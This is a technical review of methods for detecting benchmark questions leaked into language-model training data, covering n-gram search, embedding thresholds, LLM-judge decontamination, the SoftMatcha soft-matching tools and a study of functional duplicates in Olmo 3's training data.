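| Embeddings, Multi-QA encoder | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.805 |
| Embeddings, multilingual encoder | 0.934 | 0.985 | 0.111 |
| Embeddings, then LLM judge | 0.960 | 0.940 | 0.970 |

The zeros for 10-gram search are expected, because the instructions for rewriting MMLU questions allowed no more than five repeated words in a row. More surprisingly, the method also made mistakes on unaltered questions. It scored 0.816 on US history, which means that if it found all 100 copies, it also flagged 45 of the 100 random pairs. Multiple-choice questions often share long runs of text without being copies of each other. For instance, two different algebra questions both offered the options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True".

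Embedding search did far better, but not reliably. The scores imply that the Multi-QA encoder found about 70 of the 100 reworded history questions and the multilingual encoder about six. On questions translated into Chinese, the Multi-QA encoder scored 0.179 at best, while the multilingual one scored at least 0.939 in every subject, including history. Yang and colleagues do not explain why the multilingual encoder matched history questions to their Chinese translations but rarely to English rewordings.

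### Why one threshold does not fit

A different threshold might have improved the history score, but it would have caused errors in other subjects. Yang and colleagues plotted the cosine similarities among questions within each subject and found that the distributions differ widely. A threshold of 0.8 suits abstract algebra but makes reworded sociology questions hard to detect. A threshold of 0.4 produces many false matches in algebra, where different questions have similar embeddings. Setting a separate threshold for each subject would be hard in a web corpus, which covers far more than three subjects and doesn't come with its passages labeled by subject.

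The right threshold also depends on the encoder. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) ran six common encoders on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. The encoders ranked the pairs about equally well, but their scores fell in very different ranges. A threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with one encoder and 84.5% with another. Precision, measured against the human ratings, ranged from 73% down to 29%. A threshold taken from another paper is therefore useful only with the same encoder.

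To correct this, Tacheny fits a curve for each encoder that converts its cosine similarities to the human scale. With the converted scores, a threshold of 0.8 gave every encoder a precision between 79% and 86%. But the conversion never changes how pairs rank, so if a different question scores higher than a reworded copy, any threshold that accepts the copy still accepts the different question too.

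Some developers also set an upper limit. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), on a cybersecurity model, describes a search that kept pairs with cosine similarities between 0.75 and 0.95, on the assumption that exact matching had already caught anything closer. That assumption looks risky because a copy with one word changed can easily score above 0.95 and still fail an exact match, so some other check would have to catch it.

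### Retrieve, then judge

Yang and colleagues avoided the threshold by using embeddings only to propose candidates. Their method, which they call the LLM decontaminator, has four steps:

1. An encoder embeds every item in the training set and every test question.
2. For each test question, the program retrieves the k training items with the highest cosine similarity, however high or low it is.
3. The program puts the question and each retrieved item into a fixed prompt, and a strong language model such as GPT-4 answers whether the item is a rewording of the question.
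4. The program reports every pair for which the answer was "True".

The judge processes both texts together, as the re-ranking network did with newspaper articles, so it can detect a changed number or a missing "not". Running it on every pair would take far too much computation, but it is called only k times per test question. With k = 1, checking HumanEval takes 164 calls, whatever the size of the training set.

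On the rephrased English questions, this method scored between 0.94 and 0.97. The Multi-QA encoder alone did slightly better in algebra and sociology, so the judge's advantage was that it performed consistently across subjects. The judge made no false matches but missed roughly 6 to 11 of every 100 reworded questions. The test supplied the question pairs, so it measured the judge and gave little information about whether retrieval would find the copies in a large dataset.

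Yang and colleagues then ran the full method on real training data:

| Dataset | Items searched | Benchmark | Test questions matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack (4 GB sample) | 500,000 | HumanEval | 31 of 164 (18.9%) |
| StarCoder-Data (2.4 GB sample) | 500,000 | HumanEval | 26 of 164 (15.9%) |
| CodeAlpaca | 20,000 | HumanEval | 21 of 164 (12.8%) |
| RedPajama (16 GB sample) | 1,625,000 | HumanEval | 14 of 164 (8.5%) |
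| MATH training set | 7,500 | MATH test set | 79 of 5,000 (1.6%) |
| FLAN (reasoning subset) | 184,000 | MMLU | 76 of 14,042 (0.5%) |

The first two datasets and the RedPajama sample consist of code that developers use for pretraining. The samples are small parts of the full corpora, which may contain more matches. N-gram search misses some of the matches found. For example, one question in the MATH test is "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?", and its match in the training set is about how many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11. The two questions share no run of words longer than "How many".

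Other matches are not rewordings. The published example from The Stack repeats a HumanEval exercise almost word for word, with the solution attached, and exact lookup would have found it. Yang and colleagues do not report how many of the 31 matches an n-gram search would have missed, so the 18.9% measures leaked questions rather than the share of leaks that such a search misses. Some matches may also be coincidences. One HumanEval exercise is to compute the nth Fibonacci number, and the method matched it to a Fibonacci function of the kind commonly taught in programming courses. Training on that function helps a model with the exercise even if nobody copied it from the test.

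A second study, *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (2024), supports the general finding. The researchers searched two large corpora, the Pile and the Stack, for solutions to HumanEval and MBPP, another set of Python exercises. They compared both surface wording and meaning, and found solutions to a significant portion of both benchmarks. Models did much better on exercises whose solutions had close relatives in the training data, and the difficulty and length of the exercises did not explain the difference. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) describes a later search of Olmo 3's training data that used retrieval followed by a judge.

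### From 200 pairs to five billion chunks

Half of the pairs in the MMLU test were true matches. In the sample from The Stack, Yang and colleagues searched for matches to a whole benchmark and found 31 among 500,000 items, or about one in 16,000. True matches for a single question are rarer still, so a method can score well on the MMLU test and still return mostly false matches when searching a corpus.

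Precision depends on the share of chunks that truly match (π), the recall (R), and the false-positive rate (F), which is the share of non-matching chunks that the search flags.

precision = πR / ( πR + (1 − π)F )

A search that finds every true match and has a false-positive rate of 1% makes one mistake on 100 true pairs and 100 random ones, for an F1 of 0.995. A trillion tokens cut into 200-token chunks gives 5 billion chunks. If 100 of them are reworded copies of the question, the same encoder and threshold find all 100, along with 50 million false matches. About one result in 500,000 is then right, and F1 falls to 0.000004.

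The false-positive rate would have to be one in 50 million for even half of the results to be right. A test with 100 random pairs is far too small to measure a rate that low. Even if the true rate were 3%, the test would show no false positives about one time in twenty.

The 1% rate is probably too pessimistic for a web corpus. The random pairs in the MMLU test came from a single subject, while most web pages have nothing to do with abstract algebra and will score low. But even a rate of one in a million would produce 5,000 false alarms per question, or about 70 million for all of MMLU.

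Retrieving a fixed number of candidates, k, for each question limits how many pairs the judge has to check, however large the corpus. With k = 20, the judge would check about 281,000 pairs for MMLU, and if it wrongly accepted 1% of them, it would produce at most about 2,800 false alarms. But this limit can reduce recall, because the judge checks a reworded copy only if it is among the 20 nearest chunks. Word-for-word copies and similar but different questions can fill those 20 places, and a larger corpus has more of both.

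### What current encoders have changed

Yang and colleagues used encoders that are now several generations old, and newer ones are clearly better at matching translations. In *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026) collected olympiad problems that different countries had printed in different languages. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B ranked a reprint in another language first for 85% of the queries, but the figure was only 62% for a smaller set of reworded reprints in the same language. Both sets may overstate the performance of encoders that match formulas, since the researchers found the reprints partly by their shared formulas. According to *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), that encoder's multilingual gains over its predecessor came from matching translations and from classification, while its English scores fell slightly.

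Current encoders still often fail to separate texts that look almost the same but differ in meaning. *MathNet* (2026) introduced a retrieval test with 117,088 documents, in which each problem has a reworded version and several close variants that ask for something else. The best encoders ranked the reworded version first only about 5% of the time. Habibullah and colleagues point out that a variant with one small edit keeps nearly all of the query's wording, so an encoder that relies on wording ranks it above a heavily reworded copy. The strongest encoder placed the reworded version in its top ten more than 80% of the time, so it is useful for finding candidates but not for deciding which one is the match.

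Larger embedding models and specialized training help only to a limited extent. *Does My Embedding Reflect That $A = B$?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranked an equivalent mathematical statement first 17% of the time, and 27% after further training on mathematics. The problem also occurs outside mathematics. In *ALEE* (2026), a multilingual test built from small edits that change a sentence's meaning, every encoder failed on some pairs. Negations were the easiest edits to detect, while swaps of who did what to whom were harder.

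These weaknesses show up directly in decontamination. For *What Should We Remove?*, Xin (2026) searched sixteen collections of maths training problems, about 1.67 million items, for copies of questions from six benchmarks, using Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. Two reviewers labelled 594 candidate pairs without seeing any scores. On collections that had played no part in choosing a threshold, the results were as follows:

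| Rule for removing an item | Precision | Recall among candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 100% | 7% |
| Shared wording | 70% | 30% |
| Shared wording, or cosine of at least 0.80 | 16% | 99% |
| Shared wording, or cosine of at least 0.90 | 67% | 88% |
| Shared wording, or cosine of at least 0.95 | 82% | 63% |
| LLM judge for doubtful pairs | 98% | 98% |

None of the thresholds reached 90% on both measures. In a separate sample, the 0.80 rule removed 59 training problems, and reviewers found that 52 of them were different problems from the test questions. Many maths problems follow a common template with new numbers, so their embeddings are close even though their answers differ.

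The best threshold also differed between collections, as it had between MMLU subjects. The 0.90 rule had a precision of 67% on these collections but only 22% on those Xin had set aside for choosing a threshold. Weak results from the wording check explain some of the gap, but not most of it. Among the matches that the cosine test added, precision was still about 65% on these collections and 25% on the set-aside ones.

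### What current judges have changed

Judge models have improved more. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (NVIDIA, 2026), a report on two of the company's open models, describes a full system of this kind. The system cuts training samples and test questions into overlapping windows of 512 bytes, roughly 80 to 90 English words, and embeds each window with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. It scores two texts by their most similar pair of windows, so it can find a copied question inside a long page. For each test question, it picks about 20 candidates by a mix of cosine similarity and shared n-grams. Candidates with a cosine of at least 0.75, or enough shared wording, go to the judge, Claude Opus 4.6. This system uses a threshold again, but the threshold can be loose because a false match now leads to one extra call to the judge instead of a wrongly deleted document.

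NVIDIA tested the system on altered copies of questions from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents, and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. For non-matches, it used questions from similar benchmarks, a harder and much larger set than 100 random pairs. The judge made one false match in 12,763. Even at that rate, using it to check all 5 billion chunks for a single question would produce about 390,000 false alarms, so it could not replace retrieval. The whole system recovered 97% of paraphrased Terminal-Bench tasks and 93% of paraphrased GPQA questions, but only 74% and 65% of versions that generalised the problem.

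The system found matches in NVIDIA's own training data for a quarter of the problems in MATH-500, a widely used set of maths questions. Some matches were Chinese translations that asked for a slightly different quantity, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator, and shared almost no n-grams with the originals.

A judge also needs a definition of a match, and the two 2026 projects use different ones. Yang and colleagues had already found a GSM-8K test problem about the ages of Emil's family that matched a training problem about Diane, Alex and Allison. The reasoning is the same but the numbers differ, and the answers are 50 and 47. They left open whether this is contamination. Xin's reviewers counted such pairs as different problems, so they treated removing them as an error. NVIDIA's prompt has a label for questions that differ only in surface details or numbers, and the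 system deletes them if the judge rates the unfair advantage as serious. NVIDIA's stricter rule makes sense for a benchmark meant to test reasoning, and Xin's for a developer who wants to keep useful practice problems. A developer can specify either rule in the judge's prompt, but not by adjusting a cosine threshold.

Neither project shows how many copies the initial search misses in real data. Xin's 98% recall covers only pairs the search had already returned, and NVIDIA acknowledges that its system always keeps a contaminated sample if the search doesn't return it as a candidate. Xin's collections are also tiny compared with a pretraining corpus. With the same encoder and billions of chunks, many more similar questions could rank above a reworded one.

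## Word-by-word soft matching in 1.4 trillion tokens of web text

An embedding search reduces each passage to a single vector, so it can find a reworded question but cannot show which words match. *SoftMatcha 2*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a compromise between embedding search and exact lookup. The tool searches for the query's words in order, as exact lookup does, but accepts a different word in any position if the two words have similar vectors. It also allows a few extra or missing words.

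Each of these vectors represents a single word. For English, the tool uses GloVe, a published list of 400,000 words with 300 numbers for each. A word has the same vector wherever it appears, so the tool doesn't have to run an encoder over the corpus.

### Homemade bombs in Wikipedia

The idea comes from *SoftMatcha* (Deguchi, Kamoda and colleagues, 2025), which uses an inverted index, the structure behind ordinary search engines, to list every position at which each word occurs. For the query "homemade bombs", the program compares "homemade" with every word in the vocabulary and keeps the words whose cosine similarity reaches a threshold. It does the same for "bombs". It then merges the position lists within each group and reports every place where a word from the first group comes directly before a word from the second. The program does vector arithmetic only on the vocabulary, which is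 tiny compared with the corpus.

To test whether the tool could find harmful passages in training data, the researchers searched English Wikipedia, which has 3.4 billion words, for "homemade bombs". Exact matching found 107 matches. Soft matching with a threshold of 0.55 found 1,473, including "home-made grenades" and "homemade missiles". Dense retrieval returned whole articles on related topics, such as one about a nuclear bomb.

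Deguchi and colleagues did not count how many of the 1,473 passages were harmful, so the test gives little information about precision. The number of hits also depends heavily on the threshold, rising from 381 at 0.6 to 34,766 at 0.4. The choice of word vectors matters too. The search found "makeshift bomb" and "improvised bomb", which anyone looking for dangerous material would want, only when the researchers replaced GloVe with vectors from BERT, an early language model.

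This first version could not handle a modern training corpus. Its position lists grow with the corpus, and above a billion tokens, search time rose almost in proportion to corpus size. According to *SoftMatcha 2*, the index for a trillion tokens would need about 20 terabytes of working memory. With the index on disk, the slowest 5% of queries took at least 170 seconds on 55 billion tokens. The first version also could not skip words, so "the jazz musician" did not match "a fantastic jazz musician".

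### Growing the query one word at a time

A suffix array, the sorted list of positions behind infini-gram, can handle trillions of tokens. Deguchi and colleagues had decided against one because it sorts exact sequences, which cannot be loosened by merging lists. SoftMatcha 2 solves this by turning one soft query into many exact ones. For the query "olympics gold medal", it works like this:

1. The program lists the words whose vectors are close to that of "olympics", such as "olympic" and "paralympics", and keeps those that occur in the corpus.
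2. It adds to each of them every word close to "gold", such as "silver". This gives two-word candidates like "olympic gold" and "paralympics silver". It looks up each candidate in the suffix array and drops any that never occurs.
3. It extends the surviving candidates with words close to "medal" and again drops those that never occur.
4. The remaining strings are the results, each with its number of occurrences.

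The program drops strings that never occur in the text. This loses no matches, because any longer string that begins with one of them can't occur either. The program also drops candidates whose overall similarity to the query falls below a threshold.

Without this step, the number of candidates would multiply with every word. The developers counted candidates for 400 queries on a sample of 8.6 billion tokens, with a similarity threshold of 0.5. These are the typical numbers (geometric means) when only substitutions are allowed:

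| Query words processed | Strings similar enough to the query | Of these, strings in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 17 |
| 2 | 137 | 108 |
| 3 | 728 | 103 |
| 4 | 2,681 | 45 |
| 5 | 10,665 | 29 |

The numbers in the middle column grow roughly fourfold or more with each added word. Those in the right-hand column peak at two words and then fall, because most combinations of similar words are never written. The program extends only the strings counted in the right-hand column, so it never builds most of those counted in the middle one.

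The developers also derived an upper bound. Suppose that on average at most a × rⁱ candidates survive after i words, and that each survivor leads to at most A new lookups. A query of m words then needs at most this many lookups:

A × a × (1 + r + r² + … + r^(m−1)) = A × a × (1 − r^m) / (1 − r)

If r is below 1, the total stays under A × a / (1 − r) however long the query is. With the values the developers considered sufficient for their sample (A = 40, a = 300 and r = 0.7), this limit is 40,000 lookups. New text added to the corpus mostly repeats word sequences already there, so the number of different sequences grows more slowly than the corpus. Under the paper's assumptions about word frequencies, a corpus a thousand times larger needs about a hundred times as many lookups.

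Some queries don't fit this pattern. For "play an important role in the development of", 1,040 candidates remained after six words, probably because writers use so many versions of this stock phrase. In practice, pruning slows the exponential growth in lookups but doesn't stop it. Across the test queries on the full corpus, the number of lookups grew 2.3-fold with each added word, compared with 5.17-fold without pruning. Over five added words, lookups would grow about 64-fold instead of about 3,700-fold. Part of the remaining growth may be because the program lowers its threshold step by step until it has 20 results, and long queries probably need more steps.

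### Combining the words into one score

The program needs a single score for the whole string. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the cosine similarities between each query word and the word in its place, the score is

similarity = 1 − log_β [ 1 + Σ (β^(1−s_k) − 1) ]

where the sum runs over the words and β is 10,000. (Extra and missing words lower the score further.) A word that matches exactly has s = 1 and adds nothing to the sum. If only one word differs, the score is simply that word's similarity.

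The phrase "olympic silver medal" scores 0.632 as a match for "olympics gold medalist". The three word similarities are 0.864, 0.848 and 0.654, so the terms in the sum are about 2.5, 3.1 and 23.2. Adding 1 to their sum gives 29.8, whose logarithm to base 10,000 is 0.368, and subtracting that from 1 gives the score. The least similar pair of words contributes most of the penalty, but the other two pairs also lower the score. By the same formula, "bronze medals" scores about 0.62 as a match for "gold medal".

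This formula, a smooth minimum, avoids the problems of two simpler rules. The first SoftMatcha used the plain minimum, which depends only on the worst word, so "gold medal" and "gold medals" scored the same as matches for "silver medal". The other rule, adding up the shortfalls, penalises several small differences too heavily, so it puts "Theorem 1" closer to "Player 1" than to "Lemma 2".

The developers searched FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages with 1.4 trillion tokens, for "olympics gold medalist". The results included these strings:

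| String | Occurrences | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| olympics gold medalist | 838 | 1.00 |
| olympics gold medallist | 456 | 0.89 |
| olympic gold medalist | 95,816 | 0.86 |
| olympics silver medalist | 500 | 0.85 |
| olympic gold medallist | 22,506 | 0.82 |
| paralympics gold medalist | 196 | 0.66 |

Exact lookup finds only the first row and misses the usual phrase, which is more than a hundred times as common. Soft matching finds both, but it ranks the silver medalist above "olympic gold medallist", which means the same as the query. Words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors, even when swapping them changes the meaning. In a French corpus, a search for "je mange de la viande" (I eat meat) ranked a negated version above one that replaced "eat" with "consume". Sentence encoders have the same weakness.

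### Search time

On FineWeb-Edu, half of the soft searches finished within 90 milliseconds and 95% within 278 milliseconds. For exact lookup on the same corpus, 95% of searches finished within 0.34 milliseconds, compared with 11.05 milliseconds for infini-gram. The new tool stores every run of 12 tokens in sorted order and keeps a coarse index of the list in memory, so a lookup needs only one read from disk. This design limits queries to 12 tokens.

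A language model wrote the 400 test queries, and 70% of them had five tokens or fewer. Real queries may take longer. On the sample of 8.6 billion tokens, the 95th-percentile search time was 434 milliseconds for queries people had typed into Bing and 187 milliseconds for the generated ones. Looser searches are also slower. When the developers asked for 80 results with a similarity of 0.2 or more on the full corpus, the 95th-percentile time rose to 5.7 seconds.

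### Thirty-six more test questions

*SoftMatcha 2* then applied soft search to decontamination, adapting a test that Xu and colleagues had run on exact 50-character strings. The developers took every 10-token window from each of 2,564 questions in seven benchmarks, including MMLU, MATH and HumanEval. A window matched if FineWeb-Edu contained a string at least 0.6 similar to it. They flagged a question if at least 80% of its windows matched.

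Exact search flagged 338 questions, or 13.2%. Soft search added 36, and the developers checked each by hand. They classed 18 as reworded copies and 11 as the same problem with different numbers, which they call template leakage. The other seven were false matches, so precision among the additions was 81%. In one false match, a question about the mass of a carbon atom matched a definition of the atomic mass unit.

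One of the 18 reworded copies is of an MMLU question about how charges flow in direct current. A web page has almost the same sentence, without one "in", followed by the answer, "in one direction". Most of the 18 are about this close. In more than half, the web text differs from the benchmark only in punctuation or a small word such as "a". For example, one page has a comma after "GDP" that the benchmark lacks.

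Some questions are labeled contaminated on the basis of loose matches. "Which form of energy can travel through a vacuum?" is labeled contaminated because a page includes a question about which form cannot. Another question is labeled contaminated because a page mentions the same law on Native American graves, although the page is about the skeleton known as Kennewick Man.

Part of the gain also comes from how strict the exact test is. One extra comma in the middle of a 20-token question breaks the match in nearly every 10-token window, but a different exact method could still find the copy. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes searching for a shared run of eight tokens and then extending the match token by token. An extra comma in a long question would usually leave such a run on at least one side of the comma, although the developers remove a document only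 if its overall match scores 0.85 or more.

Nobody looked for copies that both searches had missed, so the increase from 338 to 367 genuine or presumed matches doesn't show that reworded questions are rare on the web. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* describes much higher rates of duplicates found by embedding search in Olmo 3's training data.

### The same problem with other numbers

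Word vectors work well for finding template leakage because numbers tend to have similar vectors. One MATH problem begins "The sum of two numbers is 25 and their difference is 11", and the task is to find the larger number, which is 18. A page in FineWeb-Edu contains the same problem with a sum of 139 and a difference of 19, where the answer is 79, followed by the solution. Six of the 11 cases came from MATH.

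Matches in this category can arise in at least two ways. Another MATH problem is about how many pages Lara read on the first day of a 248-page novel, and in the corpus she reads a 310-page one. Somebody probably copied that problem and changed the number. But sums and differences are a standard textbook exercise, and two people could easily write similar problems independently. Separating leakage from coincidence consistently is also hard. The developers counted "What is 123 / 8?" as leaked because of a page about 163/4, but rejected a match between two simple equations in x.

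Xin's reviewers treated problems with different numbers as different problems, so they would probably have rejected all 11 cases, which would cut the precision of the additions to 50%. *DVD* (2026), which introduces a test of contamination detectors, instead treats new numbers as one of four kinds of contaminated variant, along with changed names, changed settings and a restructured story. Soft search could often find variants with new numbers or names, because they keep the sentence pattern, but new settings and restructured stories usually change too many words.

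There is some evidence that seeing a problem with different numbers helps a model less than seeing the original. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained models on MATH test problems and then changed either the numbers or the wording. Either change lowered scores to the level of uncontaminated models, at every model size, so the models had memorised particular problems without learning a method that carried over. Template leakage works in the other direction, from an altered problem to the original, but a model that memorises 79 as the answer to the altered problem still gets the test question wrong. The result for wording is harder to reconcile with the large gains that Yang and colleagues got from reworded questions. Their heavy repetition of the test questions may be part of the explanation.

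Leaked problems can also appear in another language with different numbers. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports finding versions of benchmark prompts in seven other languages. One version of a puzzle about travelling a short distance used 50 metres instead of 500. SoftMatcha 2 uses separate word vectors for each language, so an English query would not find a translated copy.

### Where word-by-word matching stops

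The tool's main limit is that it matches single words only with single words, so it cannot match "U.S." with "United States" or "releases" with "gives off". Much ordinary paraphrase replaces one word with several.

A separate experiment tested how well soft search copes with heavier rewording. The developers took 400 sentences of 20 to 50 words from a pool of 10,000 web documents and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each one to avoid plagiarism. Each method then had to rank the source document first:

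| Method | Source document ranked first |
|---|---|
| Exact matching of four-word runs (infini-gram) | 65.5% |
| First SoftMatcha | 74.5% |
| BM25 (keyword ranking) | 82.8% |
| SoftMatcha 2 | 84.3% |
| SoftMatcha 2, with rare words counting for more | 85.8% |

Soft matching did much better than exact matching but only slightly better than BM25, which ignores word order and does not match synonyms. Exact matching still found nearly two-thirds of the sources, so many of the rewritten sentences must have kept some of the original phrases. The pool was also tiny, and in a trillion-token corpus far more unrelated documents would share a phrase or a few keywords with the query. The experiment did not include dense retrieval, so it cannot show whether soft matching or dense retrieval is better at finding paraphrases.

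Sentence A, "Never mix bleach with ammonia because the mixture releases toxic chloramine gas", has 12 words, which is just short enough to search for whole. Sentence B replaces "mixture" with "combination", so its score is the cosine similarity of those two words. A search for A can find B if the score is at least 0.45, the tool's usual minimum. That seems likely, since the two words have such similar uses. The contamination test requires at least 0.6. All three of A's 10-word windows contain "mixture", so either all of them match B or none do.

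A search with the whole of A would not find C, "Combining household bleach and ammonia cleaners gives off a poisonous vapour". Some words in A have close counterparts in C, such as "toxic" and "poisonous", but they are in different places, and "chloramine" has no counterpart. The shorter query "bleach with ammonia" should match "bleach and ammonia" in C, but it would also match the same words in E, which only mentions that both chemicals are common in cleaners. A searcher could run a second query for "toxic gas", which might match "poisonous vapour", and keep only pages that match both queries. That would separate C from E, but the searcher has to guess which phrases a rewording will keep.

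D is about the woman who starts coughing while cleaning the bath. It doesn't name either chemical or any gas, so replacing A's words one at a time with similar ones would not produce it.

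## Reworded benchmark problems in the training data of Olmo 3

Soft matching added only 36 test questions to those that exact search had flagged, and most of the genuine copies among them were nearly word for word. A search of Olmo 3's training data using embeddings and an LLM judge found far more, but it also counted more kinds of text as copies. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, by Ari Spiesberger, Juan Vazquez and colleagues, counts a training text as a duplicate of a test problem if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second.

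### Duplicates defined by function

One exercise in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, is to report whether two lists share any elements. In a text from Olmo 3's training data, the task is to list the shared elements. Anyone who can list them can also tell whether there are any, so the training text counts as a duplicate. The pair would not count if the easier task were in the training text and the harder one in the test.

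Spiesberger and colleagues call these texts semantic duplicates, but many of them pose a different task from the test problem, so "functional duplicates" is a clearer name. They had a language model sort 2,350 of the pairs they found by type. The pairs came from MBPP and from CodeForces, a set of problems from programming competitions:

| The training text is ... | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
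| almost word for word the same | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| a rewording in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| the same task in another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| the same task in another human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| the opposite task, with the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| a more general task | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| a different task with the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Rewordings and translations into another human language make up only 11.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 20.3% of the MBPP pairs. The largest group in both columns is different tasks with the same algorithm, and the definition is hardest to apply to these. For example, one MBPP exercise is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its match in the corpus is to find the largest sum of any run of numbers in a list. The two tasks become identical if each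 0 is replaced by +1 and each 1 by −1, but a model that has learned the second task still has to find this substitution.

### A search through 350 million texts

The search covered a random 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all the data from post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions. The post-training data consisted of about 2 million prompts with answers, 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and 169,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Altogether this was about 260 gigabytes of text, which an embedding model with 8 billion parameters processed in two days on eight GPUs. The search compared each test problem with about 350 million texts.

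Spiesberger and colleagues looked for copies of four benchmarks. They found no copies of MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries that a program generates from logic trees, and the closest text had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4. In the reinforcement-learning data, they found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a test of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles, and exact lookup could have found these too. Olmo 3's developers had reported that its ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and the copies probably explain much of that rise. The developers have since corrected the error.

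For MBPP and CodeForces, the researchers had to use language models to judge which texts were duplicates. They took the 100 closest texts to each test problem from each of five training datasets, and Gemini 3 Flash labelled each pair of problem and text. A stronger Gemini model then checked whether the training text in each flagged pair supplied the algorithm that the test problem needs. Every MBPP problem had at least one functional duplicate, as did 75.9% of the 468 CodeForces problems.

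The figure for MBPP is less surprising given that any programming course might include its exercises. One is to compute the volume of a sphere, and its match is a one-line function in another programming language. Another is to remove the odd numbers from a list. Programmers often write such functions without having seen MBPP.

Many CodeForces problems are too distinctive for a match to be a coincidence. In one, Alice and Bob take turns eating cakes, and Alice may eat only a cake that is tastier than all those she has already eaten. A text in the post-training data describes the same game with the same names and input limits, so somebody almost certainly reworded the original. The text counts as a duplicate because the task is the same. However, the program attached to it is wrong because it chooses the best outcome for Alice on Bob's turns as well, so a model that learned this answer would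 still fail the test problem.

### What the standard filters remove

Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published decontamination methods on the pairs they had confirmed. The table gives the share of pairs that each method would have removed:

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character strings, as for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| 13-grams, as for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
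| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash (0.8 or above) with 13-gram containment | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Code embeddings (cosine of 0.8 or above) | not run | 0.20% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

MinHash did worst because its threshold requires two texts to share most of their wording. But the embedding filter, which used an encoder built for program code, removed only one MBPP pair in 500. An embedding search with a strict threshold can therefore miss nearly as many functional duplicates as an n-gram search.

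The comparison is biased against n-gram methods because Olmo 3's developers had already filtered their data by n-grams. That filtering had probably removed many of the copies that n-gram methods can find before the search began. The percentages therefore cover only the leaks that remained after filtering.

All the confirmed pairs came from an embedding search, so the study cannot show how many duplicates that search missed. Only 28.4% of CodeForces problems had a duplicate as their closest match, but the judge found one in the top 100 matches for 75.9%, and checking further down the list would very likely find more. With a single candidate per question, Yang and colleagues' method would have missed most of the affected CodeForces problems. MBPP was easier, since about 90% of its problems had a duplicate as their closest match.

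A cosine threshold would not have reliably separated duplicates from other texts. Among the pairs that the judge labelled, fewer than 1% of those with a cosine below about 0.35 were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and reached 60% to 85% above 0.8, though few pairs scored that high. A developer who deleted everything above 0.8 would delete some texts that were not duplicates and leave in all the duplicates with middling scores.

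### How far to trust the judge

To check the judge, the researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand. The judge accepted at least 96% of the pairs labelled exact or equivalent. But when the training problem was more general than the test problem, it missed 30.4% of pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of any group of non-duplicates. Because the judge missed more pairs than it wrongly accepted, the researchers treat their totals as lower bounds.

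For CodeForces, that conclusion is doubtful. With up to 500 candidates for each of 468 problems, the judge had as many as 234,000 pairs to label. Of these, 1,150 passed both checks, or about one in 200. If the two checks together let through one non-duplicate in 400, about half of the confirmed pairs would be mistakes. The hand-labelled sample contained fewer than a hundred CodeForces non-duplicates, too few to rule out such a low error rate. A problem counts as contaminated if even one of its candidates passes, so a few errors spread over many problems could raise the 75.9% considerably. The result for MBPP is much more reliable, because around 40% of the texts sampled from the closest 0.1% were duplicates.

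The same difficulty affects the smaller open models that Spiesberger and colleagues trained on the judge's labels. Developers could use these models to filter a corpus without paying for a large judge. The CodeForces model had a precision of 97% and a recall of 84% on a test set in which a quarter of the pairs were duplicates. If only one pair in 200 were a duplicate, the same error rates would give a precision of about 35%.

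### Training a model on the duplicates

Whether the duplicates matter depends on what a model learns from them. Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half, trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on versions of one half, and tested it on the original problems from both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied worked reasoning for the training problems. For comparison, they also trained the model on the texts in the corpus that lay closest to the test problems but were not duplicates. These are the scores, in per cent:

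| Training texts | MuSR, seen half | MuSR, unseen half | ZebraLogic, seen half | ZebraLogic, unseen half | MBPP, seen half | MBPP, unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0 | – | 36.9 | – | 46.4 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 |
| Functional duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |
| Close non-duplicates | – | 65.3–68.6 | – | 22.9 | – | 48.8 |

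On MuSR, the duplicates were new stories written around the original's logic tree or a slightly altered version of it. Training on them raised the score by about 20 points, as much as training on exact copies did, and the gain was just as large on mysteries that the model had not seen in any form. Scores on a second set of detective puzzles stayed flat. The researchers call this shallow generalization, meaning that the model improves on the whole benchmark but not on related ones. The second set is a weak control, though, because Olmo 3 scored 28% on it before this training and random guessing scores about 24%.

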